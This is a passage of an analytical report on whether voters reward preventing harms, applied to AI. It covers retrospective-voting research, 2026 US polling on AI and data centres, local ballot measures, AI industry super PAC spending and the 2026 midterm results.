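Lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic were a highly visible form of prevention. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Political Support*, used a survey that was already under way in 15 West European countries when lockdowns began. People who answered just after a lockdown started were more likely to say they would vote for the governing party than those who answered just before. So voters can support a disruptive precaution while its benefits are still uncertain. However, Dominik Schraff (2021), in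 *Political Trust During the Covid-19 Pandemic*, traced a similar rise in trust in the Netherlands to growing infections rather than to the lockdown, so frightened people may rally to whoever is in charge, whatever the policy.

Voters also punished a government they thought had failed. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 US Presidential Election* (Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth, 2021) found that Donald Trump lost more votes in counties with more Covid cases. The effect seemed strongest in states that had issued no stay-at-home orders. The paper estimated that Trump would probably have won if cases had been 5% lower, although in such a close election many other small changes could have had the same result.

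Covid was already killing people when governments acted, and voters could follow the death count every day. Covid is therefore a good guide to how voters might treat an official who stops dangerous work during an AI emergency, the second of the four degrees of control, but a poorer guide to how they would respond to conditions imposed on developers before anyone has been hurt.

### Blaming the wrong people

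Punishing officials gives them a reason to prevent harm only if voters blame those who could have done something about it. Achen and Bartels (2004) argued in *Blind Retrospection* that voters often don't do this. They claimed that people regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks if someone can connect the event to the government.

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Holidaymakers stayed away, and resorts reported vacancy rates of about 75% at the height of the season. Achen and Bartels found that when President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November, he lost about 3 percentage points in the four counties that depended on beach tourism, relative to the rest of the state. They allowed for his 1912 result and for counties with strong party machines.

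Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012 and found no reliable effect on how the president's party did in the counties where they happened. They also reran the New Jersey comparison in 396 ways, changing which counties counted as beach counties, which counties they left out and how they allowed for party machines. The effect was not statistically significant in 74% of these versions.

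They also compared coastal with inland counties in 593 state-level results from presidential elections, leaving out any state with a recent fatal attack. The gap was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32% of these comparisons, so coastal and inland voters often shift differently for reasons unrelated to sharks.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed shark attacks matter in general. Unlike most attacks, those in 1916 cost a whole region its income, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. They objected that many of the 396 versions ignored the state's history. One version, for example, counted Hudson County, with its docks and warehouses, as a beach county. Even the weaker versions they discussed put Wilson's loss at 2 to 3 points.

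They have a point about the docks, but they have no good answer to the 593 comparisons. They said the comparisons show only that many things influence elections. That is true, but it is also why a gap of 3 points between four counties and the rest of one state is weak evidence about sharks.

The evidence from individual towns is weaker still. Achen and Bartels compared beach towns with nearby inland towns in one county, but left out Seaside Park because they thought it had split in two. Fowler and Hall found from boundary records that it had not. Including it cut the estimated loss from 12.8 points to 5.6, which was no longer statistically significant. The same comparison across all four beach counties showed no loss. Achen and Bartels still defended the omission, arguing that electoral procedures on the shore had changed since 1916.

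The shark attacks therefore can't show that voters punish blindly. Achen and Bartels's study of droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century gives the wider claim better support, since voters punished the president's party most of the time. Achen and Bartels note that their critics did not address this study. However, Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage by itself had no clear effect on votes. Even a solid effect wouldn't settle whether voters were foolish, because a shock also changes what they can learn about an incumbent, as *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues.

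Both sides agree that most shark attacks have no political effect. Achen and Bartels argue that this is because suffering rarely affects votes unless politicians or organised groups turn it into a political issue. They found no sign that voters punished incumbents for the Spanish flu of 1918, which killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Fowler and Hall object that Achen and Bartels criticise voters both for reacting to shark attacks and for not reacting to flu. But Achen and Bartels' explanation fits 2020, when Trump's opponents spent months blaming him for Covid deaths.

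### Whom workers blame for automation

Job losses are the AI harm voters are most likely to notice first, but research on earlier automation suggests they may blame something other than AI. In *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), Nicole Wu used a large national survey from the 2016 American election and found that workers whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration. This held even after she allowed for the usual explanations of these attitudes. She concluded that people tend to blame foreigners for losses that machines helped cause.

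This evidence is indirect, because Wu inferred blame from workers' views on trade and immigration. Many jobs that are easy to automate are also easy to move abroad, so some of these workers may have had good reason to worry about trade. But automation seems to have affected elections. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, found that support for Trump in 2016 was higher in areas where industry had adopted more robots. He had campaigned against trade deals and immigration and proposed little about automation. If robot adoption did shift votes to him, it helped remove the governing party but didn't lead to any policy on robots.

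Correcting voters' beliefs about a threat may not change the policies they support. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. This convinced them that automation was a threat, but it did not change their views on welfare, trade or immigration.

All three studies used evidence from before chatbots could do much office work. A clerk whose employer announces that an AI system will take over her job knows what is replacing her, while a factory worker in a declining town may not know what replaced him. But the clerk may still blame her employer rather than a senator who voted against AI rules.

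### What a committed minority can do

Most of this evidence concerns the average voter, but politicians also watch for smaller groups that might change sides over a single issue. In *How Elections Matter*, List and Sturm (2006) tested whether such groups influence environmental policy, which decides few people's votes. Their test used the term limits that many American states set for governors. If elections don't influence environmental policy, governors should treat it the same way whether or not they can stand again.

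*Politics and environmental policy* (Sturm and List, 2002), an early version of the work, applied this test to governors' decisions from 1960 to 1998. It found that elections strongly affected these decisions, contrary to the common view that lobbying mostly settles minor issues. In states where many people belonged to environmental organisations, governors spent more on the environment while they could still be re-elected, and in states where few did, they spent less.

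This is the best evidence that a minority who care strongly about one issue can change policy without waiting for a disaster. It is indirect, because List and Sturm inferred the pressure from governors' behaviour and did not observe anyone's vote. The same pressure may also lead a governor to weaken AI rules to win re-election, if more of the state's voters fear losing investment than fear AI.

### What applies to a disaster that has never happened

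Voters probably reward preventing AI harms even less than they reward preventing floods. A town that floods every decade can compare the flooding before and after it builds a levee. Healy and Malhotra could calculate what a dollar of preparedness saves only because they had records of thousands of disasters. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for testing AI models, so an official has much less to tell voters about the benefits.

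The findings on relief apply only to AI harms that officials can compensate people for, such as lost jobs or a hacked bank account. The German example suggests that voters will reward officials for this compensation, which gives politicians a reason to prepare for the aftermath but little reason to make the harm less likely. The studies don't show how people would vote if compensation were impossible because the damage was too great or too many people had died.

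Hurricane Katrina is a more hopeful precedent. After seeing the flood in Louisiana, Californians paid to prevent one in their own state, so one disaster can persuade voters to prevent another. A serious but limited AI incident might persuade them to accept conditions on developers, the third degree of control. But Californians already knew what a flood was and which levees needed work, whereas an attack by AI agents on a software company, for example, may not make people worry about AI-designed weapons. Legislators may also have only a year or two to act before interest fades.

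List and Sturm's finding depends least on an earlier disaster, because governors responded to voters who already cared about the environment, and people can care about a danger before it has harmed anyone. But environmental groups could point to smog and dirty rivers, and they had years to recruit members. An AI safety movement would have to win over enough voters to matter in an election while the worst harms are still predictions.

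## What polls show about AI as a voting issue

An AI safety movement needs voters who care enough about AI to change how they vote. American pollsters asked about AI often in 2026. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but fewer than one voter in a hundred named AI or data centres as the issue that would decide their vote. These figures can both be right because polls can measure what people think, how strongly they think it, or how much weight they give the issue when they vote.

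### What people think and how strongly

In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked American adults about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". The question about human control came from the same poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollster's own account, reports that just as many people wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. Only about half considered promoting innovation highly important.

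Opinions about AI in general are often mild, but data centres provoke stronger feelings. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society but only 17% called it extremely bad (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built locally, and 48% were strongly opposed. About two-thirds of the opponents therefore felt strongly, while only three in ten of the people who thought AI was bad for society chose the most extreme answer. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it fits the fact that candidates campaigned mostly about data centres.

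### Picking one issue or rating many

The share of voters who seem to care about AI depends heavily on how the question is asked. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. People answered in their own words, so the question picked up only what was already on their minds. Economic issues came first with 29%, while fewer than 4% named AI, too few for it to appear in the published list.

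A list of issues can remind people of ones they might have forgotten, but it can also leave some out. Navigator Research (2026) left AI off its list when it asked in February what Congress should prioritize, so respondents could not choose it. Echelon Insights (2026) included AI in a list of 16 issues in June, and 1% of voters called it the biggest issue facing the country, while another 3% put it second. In a July survey with the same list, published by the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% put it first and 2% second.

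Results were similar just before the election. In the October New York Times/Siena poll, under 1% said AI and data centres were the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That is fewer than 35 of the 3,494 people polled, too few to determine whether they were worried about unemployment, extinction or local data centre construction. An October NBC News poll found that 3% considered AI data centres the country's most important issue, according to the magazine Reason.

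Far more voters call AI important when they rate issues one at a time. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. But AI ranked eleventh of the 16 issues in that survey, and the average voter called about eight of them very important, since the percentages for all 16 add up to 823.

Gallup asked voters to rate 11 issues, and the Cato Institute reports that AI and data centres came tenth, ahead of only climate change. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that 29% of voters called climate change extremely important and about 40% said the same of immigration. The figure for AI and data centres must therefore be between those two, compared with 50% for the economy.

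In Pew's survey, 54% of those backing Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Some of this gap may have little to do with AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most issues in Gallup's poll as more important than Republicans did, and the same was true of 12 of the 16 issues in Pew's survey.

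### Questions that raise support for regulation

The highest figures come from questions about hypothetical candidates. In late September, Quinnipiac University found that nearly three-quarters of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy described the choice as between a candidate who wants guardrails and one who is "more go, go, go". Respondents know nothing else about either candidate. On a real ballot, the candidate who favours guardrails may also belong to a party the voter opposes or want to raise taxes, which is the bundling problem Besley and Coate described.

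Policy groups publish polls too, often to persuade legislators that a position is popular. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, published by one such group, the Rainey Center, reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Because the question combines the two issues, someone who wants to protect jobs but doubts the value of regulation would probably still say yes. The question also omits trade-offs, such as slower growth or less attention to health care, and few people object to a candidate having a plan.

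In an AP-NORC poll shortly before the election, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about eight in ten for lowering the cost of living, according to the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. The figure for AI laws is half the share of adults who told the same pollster in September that human control was highly important. The two samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that many people who support the goal don't think Congress should spend much of its time on it.

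| Poll in 2026 | Sample | What voters did | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniller and colleagues (Pew), 6–12 July | 2,779 registered voters | Named one issue for candidates to discuss, in their own words | Under 4% |
| Puck, July | Voters | Picked the country's biggest issue from a list of 16 | 2% |
| New York Times/Siena, 12–19 October | 3,494 likely voters | Gave the most important issue in deciding their vote | Under 1%, including data centres |
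| NBC News, October | Voters | Gave the most important issue facing the country | 3%, for AI data centres |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | 1,057 registered voters | Rated the importance of 11 issues to their vote | 10th, including data centres |
| Pew Research Center, published 8 October | Registered voters | Rated the importance of 16 issues to their vote | 44% "very important", 11th |
| AP-NORC, October | Registered voters | Rated priorities for the next Congress | About 40% "high priority", for new AI laws |
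| Quinnipiac, late September | Voters | Reacted to an imaginary candidate who wants guardrails | Nearly 75% more likely to support |

Poll questions that force a choice are the better guide for an official deciding whether to risk a quarrel with donors over AI, because voters have to choose in an election too. But a person whose main issue is the cost of living would not be counted in the 1%, even though they may choose between two candidates who seem equally good on prices by comparing their positions on AI. A small group can also matter, as List and Sturm found with environmental voters. In a House race with 300,000 votes, 1% is 3,000 people, enough to decide a close contest if they would all change sides for the same policy.

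### Jobs, electricity bills and extinction

A poll question about "AI and data centres" combines worries that call for very different laws. The ABC/Post/Ipsos pollsters asked about several dangers separately. Of the adults they surveyed, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions. A smaller share, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans.

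The large number of people who rate the risk of catastrophe from AI as high is hard to reconcile with the under 1% who would vote mainly on AI for any reason. Those who would vote mainly out of fear of catastrophe must be fewer still. One explanation is that people readily give high ratings to dangers, as they do to issues, and many who tick "high risk" don't believe it firmly enough to act on it. Another is that they see nothing an official could do. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then mentioned the film *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities of every age group had similar doubts about government policy.

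If people don't really believe in the danger of extinction, advocates need to convince them. If they believe in it but think politics is useless, a credible bill might be enough to win their votes. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking the same people about extinction, what government can achieve and how they will vote.

The human-control figure doesn't measure how many people fear catastrophe, because keeping AI under human control could mean preventing a takeover or just having a person make decisions about loans. Answers about job losses are easier to interpret. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The share who thought AI did more harm than good in education had grown. That question is the closest these polls come to measuring parents' concerns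 about children.

People oppose data centres for several reasons. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, nearly a third of opponents mentioned the climate or the environment, and another 18% expressed a general distrust of AI, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026), a Spanish version of the Times's article. Reason's Christian Britschgi argues instead that voters are primarily concerned about electricity prices. He thinks the 3% in NBC's poll understates the issue because anger about data centres adds to anger about living costs, which more voters named as their top concern.

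Britschgi may be right that some of the cost-of-living vote is about data centres. But officials can satisfy voters who are angry about electricity bills with a law that makes the companies pay for their own power, without placing any conditions on how they train or test models. Voters who distrust AI itself are more likely to support such conditions, but they made up fewer than one in five data-centre opponents in the September poll.

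### How opinion has changed

Worry about AI rose well before 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and was still at 50% in 2025. In July 2026, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 63% of voters were more concerned and 14% were more excited. Emerson used a different sample and question, so comparing its result with Pew's doesn't prove that concern rose 13 points in a year.

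In Emerson's polls, opposition to data centres rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Support fell only from 33% to 27%, so most of the new opponents had probably been undecided. Concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over a similar period. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were highly concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier.

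The share of people voting mainly on AI was under 1% in the Times/Siena poll of 8–13 September and still under 1% in mid-October, after a month in which the heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace and OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The share could have doubled and stayed below 1%, but there was no large shift. This is consistent with Achen and Bartels's argument that events rarely affect votes until politicians turn them into a political issue.

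### Which party voters trust

To punish one party over AI, a voter needs to think the other would do better. In July, 51% of adults told Pew they agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. The share choosing "neither" was higher for AI than for any of the other 11 subjects in the survey, and the next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, but Pew's result suggests that about half had no preference until they were pushed to choose.

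In the September Times/Siena poll, likely voters preferred the Republicans on AI by 42% to 40%. In the October poll, they preferred the Democrats by 48% to 37%, according to JNS's *Trump approval hits record low as Democrats gain edge ahead of midterms*. This 13-point swing is larger than sampling error can easily explain. General discontent with the Republicans doesn't explain it well either, since the Democrats' lead on health care shrank from 24 points to 20 between the same two polls. The lead on immigration also shrank, based on a comparison with the figures in Fox 5 New York's *Democrats gaining advantage ahead of midterms as Trump's ratings sink* (2026).

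President Trump came out against any regulation of AI on 14 September, the day after the first poll ended. The timing suggests that voters noticed, although many other things happened that month. If they did, a party can gain trust on AI when its opponent takes an unpopular position, which makes Arnold's argument about opinions that a challenger could arouse more plausible. However, trust rose without any visible increase in the number of people voting on the issue.

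AP-NORC's poll was less favorable to both parties. Few adults thought either had an advantage on AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Much of that disapproval may come from people who dislike Trump in general, since 64% disapproved of his overall performance as president in July.

Voters who support regulating AI don't necessarily want Congress to do it. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

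### Britain and the European Union

Surveys outside the United States have found similar support for rules. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in their previous survey. In a European Commission Eurobarometer survey published the same year, 84% of EU citizens agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency. Few people would oppose careful management, so the Eurobarometer result is weak evidence of which rules Europeans would accept. Neither survey showed whether these opinions affect how people vote.

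### What congressional staff expected of voters

Officials respond to what they believe about voters, and much of that belief comes from their staff. In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional aides in its recurring Canvass survey which three issues would matter most to Americans choosing a candidate in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

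Aides can misjudge the public. Only 5% of them chose voting rights and protecting democracy, but 22% of respondents to Echelon's June survey called the state of democracy the first or second biggest issue facing the country. Aides' judgement on AI was close to that of voters, 4% of whom ranked it first or second in the same survey.

The aides answered before most of the year's events, including the attack on Hugging Face and much of the turn against data centres. In October, 61% of registered voters told Pew that they disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 43% disliked them a lot. An aide therefore had good reason to warn a senator against welcoming a data centre, but much less reason, based on the same month's polls, to expect her to lose her seat over a vote on testing frontier models.

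## Elections in which AI was an issue, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, a year before the midterms, Georgians angry about electricity bills and data centres voted out two Republican members of the state commission that regulates electricity companies. Georgia Power's bills had risen six times in two years and averaged $175 a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025), an Associated Press report. The company was also proposing to spend $15 billion on new generating capacity, mainly for data centres. Peter Hubbard, one of the Democratic winners, had accused the commission's Republicans of "rubber-stamping" the increases.

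This is what one would expect from Besley and Coate's work on elected regulators, since electricity was almost the only issue in the race. But the commission regulates Georgia Power, not the AI companies that use its electricity.

The same anger helped Republicans in New Jersey. In the election for governor that month, voters who called electricity a major problem preferred the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, according to the exit poll reported by CBS News (2025), though he lost. Democrats held the governorship there, while Republicans held the commission seats in Georgia, so voters who were angry about bills seem to have turned against whichever party was in charge, as retrospective voting would predict. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of whose AI policy they preferred.

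Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer who had founded a party called Team Mirai, won a seat in Japan's upper house in the July 2025 election. He campaigned mainly on using digital technology in politics and government, not on restraining the companies that build AI.

### The result in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats took both chambers of Congress from the Republicans. They won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority at an election since 1990, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They also gained nine Senate seats, rising from 47 to 56. This was their largest Senate gain at one election since 1958, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

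Democrats also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio, three states with many data centres. The winners' platforms included hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026) and Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) both report these three gains and a fourth in Iowa, and International Business Times also lists Nevada among the Democratic wins. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the sitting governor, Greg Abbott. Term limits kept the governors of Georgia and Ohio from running again.

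### AI as one factor among many

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Three-quarters would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 57% thought AI would mostly hurt society.

Voters rated each issue separately, as they had in the Pew and Gallup surveys, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 1% or so who named AI as their main issue in October. Roughly nine in ten called corruption a crucial or major factor, and about as many said the same of living costs. AI and data centres therefore mattered to many voters but came well behind the subjects that dominated the campaign. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also acknowledges that they were not the most crucial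 issue. The NBC question, like some of the pre-election polls, asked about AI and data centres together, although some news reports mentioned only data centres.

Many voters who disliked data centres did not vote against the party that promoted them. Democrats won about 56% of the national House vote, while 76% of voters opposed a local data centre. Even if every Democratic voter opposed one, about another 20% of voters did too and voted for someone else. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

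### The votes on data centres

Some towns and counties in ten states held direct votes on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures on 3 November and reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception usually cited is Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before large industrial projects could be approved, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

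Other counts of these measures differ, partly because some journalists wrote before all the votes were counted and partly because the counts cover different periods. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) used a total from the election website Ballotpedia that included measures from earlier in the year. Trackers also had to decide what counts as a data-centre measure. One list included a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, and Harwood's rule covered industrial projects in general.

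Counting the measures that passed can also mislead, because some measures asked voters to permit a data centre, and opponents won when those failed. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* describes a tracker of 46 measures. All 33 measures to limit data centres were on course to pass, and 11 of the 13 to permit them were on course to fail. Opponents were therefore winning 44 of the 46 votes, though only 35 measures were passing.

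| Count reported by | Measures | Results in favour of limits | What explains the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The National Law Review | 41 | 40 | 3 November only, counting finished |
| Reason | 41 | 39 | 3 November only, written the next day |
| Engadget | 45 | 33, with 6 more likely | Early on 4 November, five places without results |
| Tom's Hardware | 46 | 44 projected | Includes measures to permit data centres |
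| Chen | 47 decided, of at least 50 | 46 | All of 2026 |

Opponents of data centres won nearly everywhere, usually by a lot. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* that the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union counted 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. That is a tiny number compared with the 119 million or more votes in the House elections. The places weren't typical either. Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and petitions are to be expected where opponents are already organised. But 77% is almost the same as the 76% of voters nationally who opposed a local data centre, so these towns may not have been unusually hostile.

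The measures give voters the third degree of control over land and electricity, which is setting conditions beforehand. Some are severe. One Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). But many only limit projects above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or impose a 180-day pause. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review suggests that owners of existing data centres may even benefit from less competition and higher rents.

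Local bans have hardly slowed data centre construction so far. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. A company that cannot build in one town can look for another. Local voters can keep a data centre away from their homes, but they have much less influence over how many are built nationally and no influence over what runs in them.

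### The AI industry's money

AI executives and investors tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A competing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

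Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) traces the two networks' spending through Federal Election Commission records. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who sought the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District. Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, finished second in the June primary.

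Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters rejected AI rules. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about it could choose either man. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's money "buried" Bores, but he had nearly twice as much AI money on his side as against him. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent just over $8.1 million opposing him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

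The race may still discourage other legislators. They have seen that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of hostile spending, and they can't count on anyone spending $15 million to defend them. A legislator facing spending on this scale could easily lose more than the quarter of a percentage point that the official in the earlier worked example would risk.

Public First did better in North Carolina. In March, Representative Valerie Foushee survived a primary challenge from Nida Allam with the help of more than $1.6 million from one of its super PACs, according to Miller and colleagues. Her win is weak evidence about voters' views on AI because she already held the seat and, as *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports, both networks' advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI. This suggests that the networks didn't expect the subject to win votes, and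 it meant that voters learned little from the advertisements about what the donors wanted.

Both networks then largely stopped supporting candidates in general elections. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. This money was unlikely to change who won, but it might earn the winners' goodwill.

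South Carolina was the main exception. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The industry may have backed a candidate who was already losing, since the money came in the final weeks, as the seat increasingly looked in danger. Her loss therefore doesn't show that the industry's support hurt her.

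Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He is right if the aim was to elect a friendlier Congress, but the money may also have been meant to make legislators hesitate before writing another bill like the RAISE Act, and the election results don't show whether it did.

### Did AI move votes?

Democrats would very probably have won the House even if AI had not been an issue. They won the national vote by about 14 points. Even if all of the 3% who put AI data centres first in NBC's October poll had switched from a Republican to a Democrat over data centres, those switches would account for only 6 of the 14 points. Others may have changed their votes partly because of AI, but prices, corruption and the war with Iran also hurt Republicans.

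The issue of AI could more easily have decided individual seats. Virginia Foxx, a Republican who had represented part of North Carolina since 2005, lost by about 330 votes, and Scott DesJarlais of Tennessee lost by about 280. Almost any issue that mattered to a few hundred people could have changed the result in those districts.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers evidence of a wider effect. The magazine had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election, 13 were boosters.

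That figure means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If 87% of them were boosters, one would expect 13 of any 15 to be boosters, whether or not voters cared about AI. Even if the share were only 70%, a random group of 15 would include at least 13 boosters about one time in eight. The article doesn't give the share, but it does report that congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres, on the booster side of the scale, compared with 1.97 for Democrats. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* sorted 256 members and found a strikingly partisan divide, although its reporter called his method subjective. Both findings suggest that boosters were also common among Republicans who kept their seats.

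The list was also incomplete. By late November about 35 House Republicans had lost to Democrats, more than twice as many as Newsweek had counted. Newsweek's Senate figures are unreliable too. It reported two defeated senators out of five as 60%, and Ashley Hinson of Iowa, one of the defeated boosters it named, was a House member running for an open Senate seat.

A survey of 1,000 American adults in August provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers described it in an article for The Conversation, republished by Talking Points Memo (2026). Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Party affiliation explains much of that gap, because 76% of Democrats but only 52% of Republicans opposed data centres. If the country had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, Democrats would make up 59% of the opponents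 who belong to either party, even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

The researchers therefore controlled for party, ideology and demographics, and opponents of data centres were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic. But the article doesn't give the size of the remaining difference or show which opinion came first. Trump praised data centres loudly, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centres too. Controlling for party wouldn't remove this effect among Republicans and independents who had turned against him.

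The most direct evidence against an effect comes from advertising. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, according to an analysis cited by Reason. Before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing badly. Reason's Christian Britschgi suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres by then, so the issue did little to distinguish Democrats from them.

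A simpler explanation is that candidates buy more advertising in close races, where Democrats do worse than in safe ones. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, found messages about technology in 86% of the Senate races rated as toss-ups and in all the toss-up races for governor. The advertising comparison is good evidence of failure only if it accounts for how well each Democrat would have been expected to do without the advertising.

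Sherrod Brown's win in Ohio shows how hard it is to tell from a single race whether data centres affected the result. He made them central to his campaign and called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". He won by 50% to 45.1% in a state that Trump had carried three times, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). But a Democrat who campaigned on the economy and the administration's record also won in Kansas, where the party had not won a Senate seat since 1932, so Brown might have won on those issues too.

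Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing districts, as Healy and Malhotra did for disaster spending. If data centres changed votes, Republicans should have lost more support since 2024 near proposed sites than in similar places without one. Until someone makes that comparison, the most reasonable conclusion is that data centres added an unknown amount to existing anger about prices and corruption, and probably did not decide which party controls the House.

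### Sites and bills, or frontier models

Voters mostly judged data centers and their effects. In the August survey, when asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15% mentioned their quality of life, and 10% mentioned utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. One respondent in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to what advocates of frontier regulation want. People with that view were a small part of the opposition.

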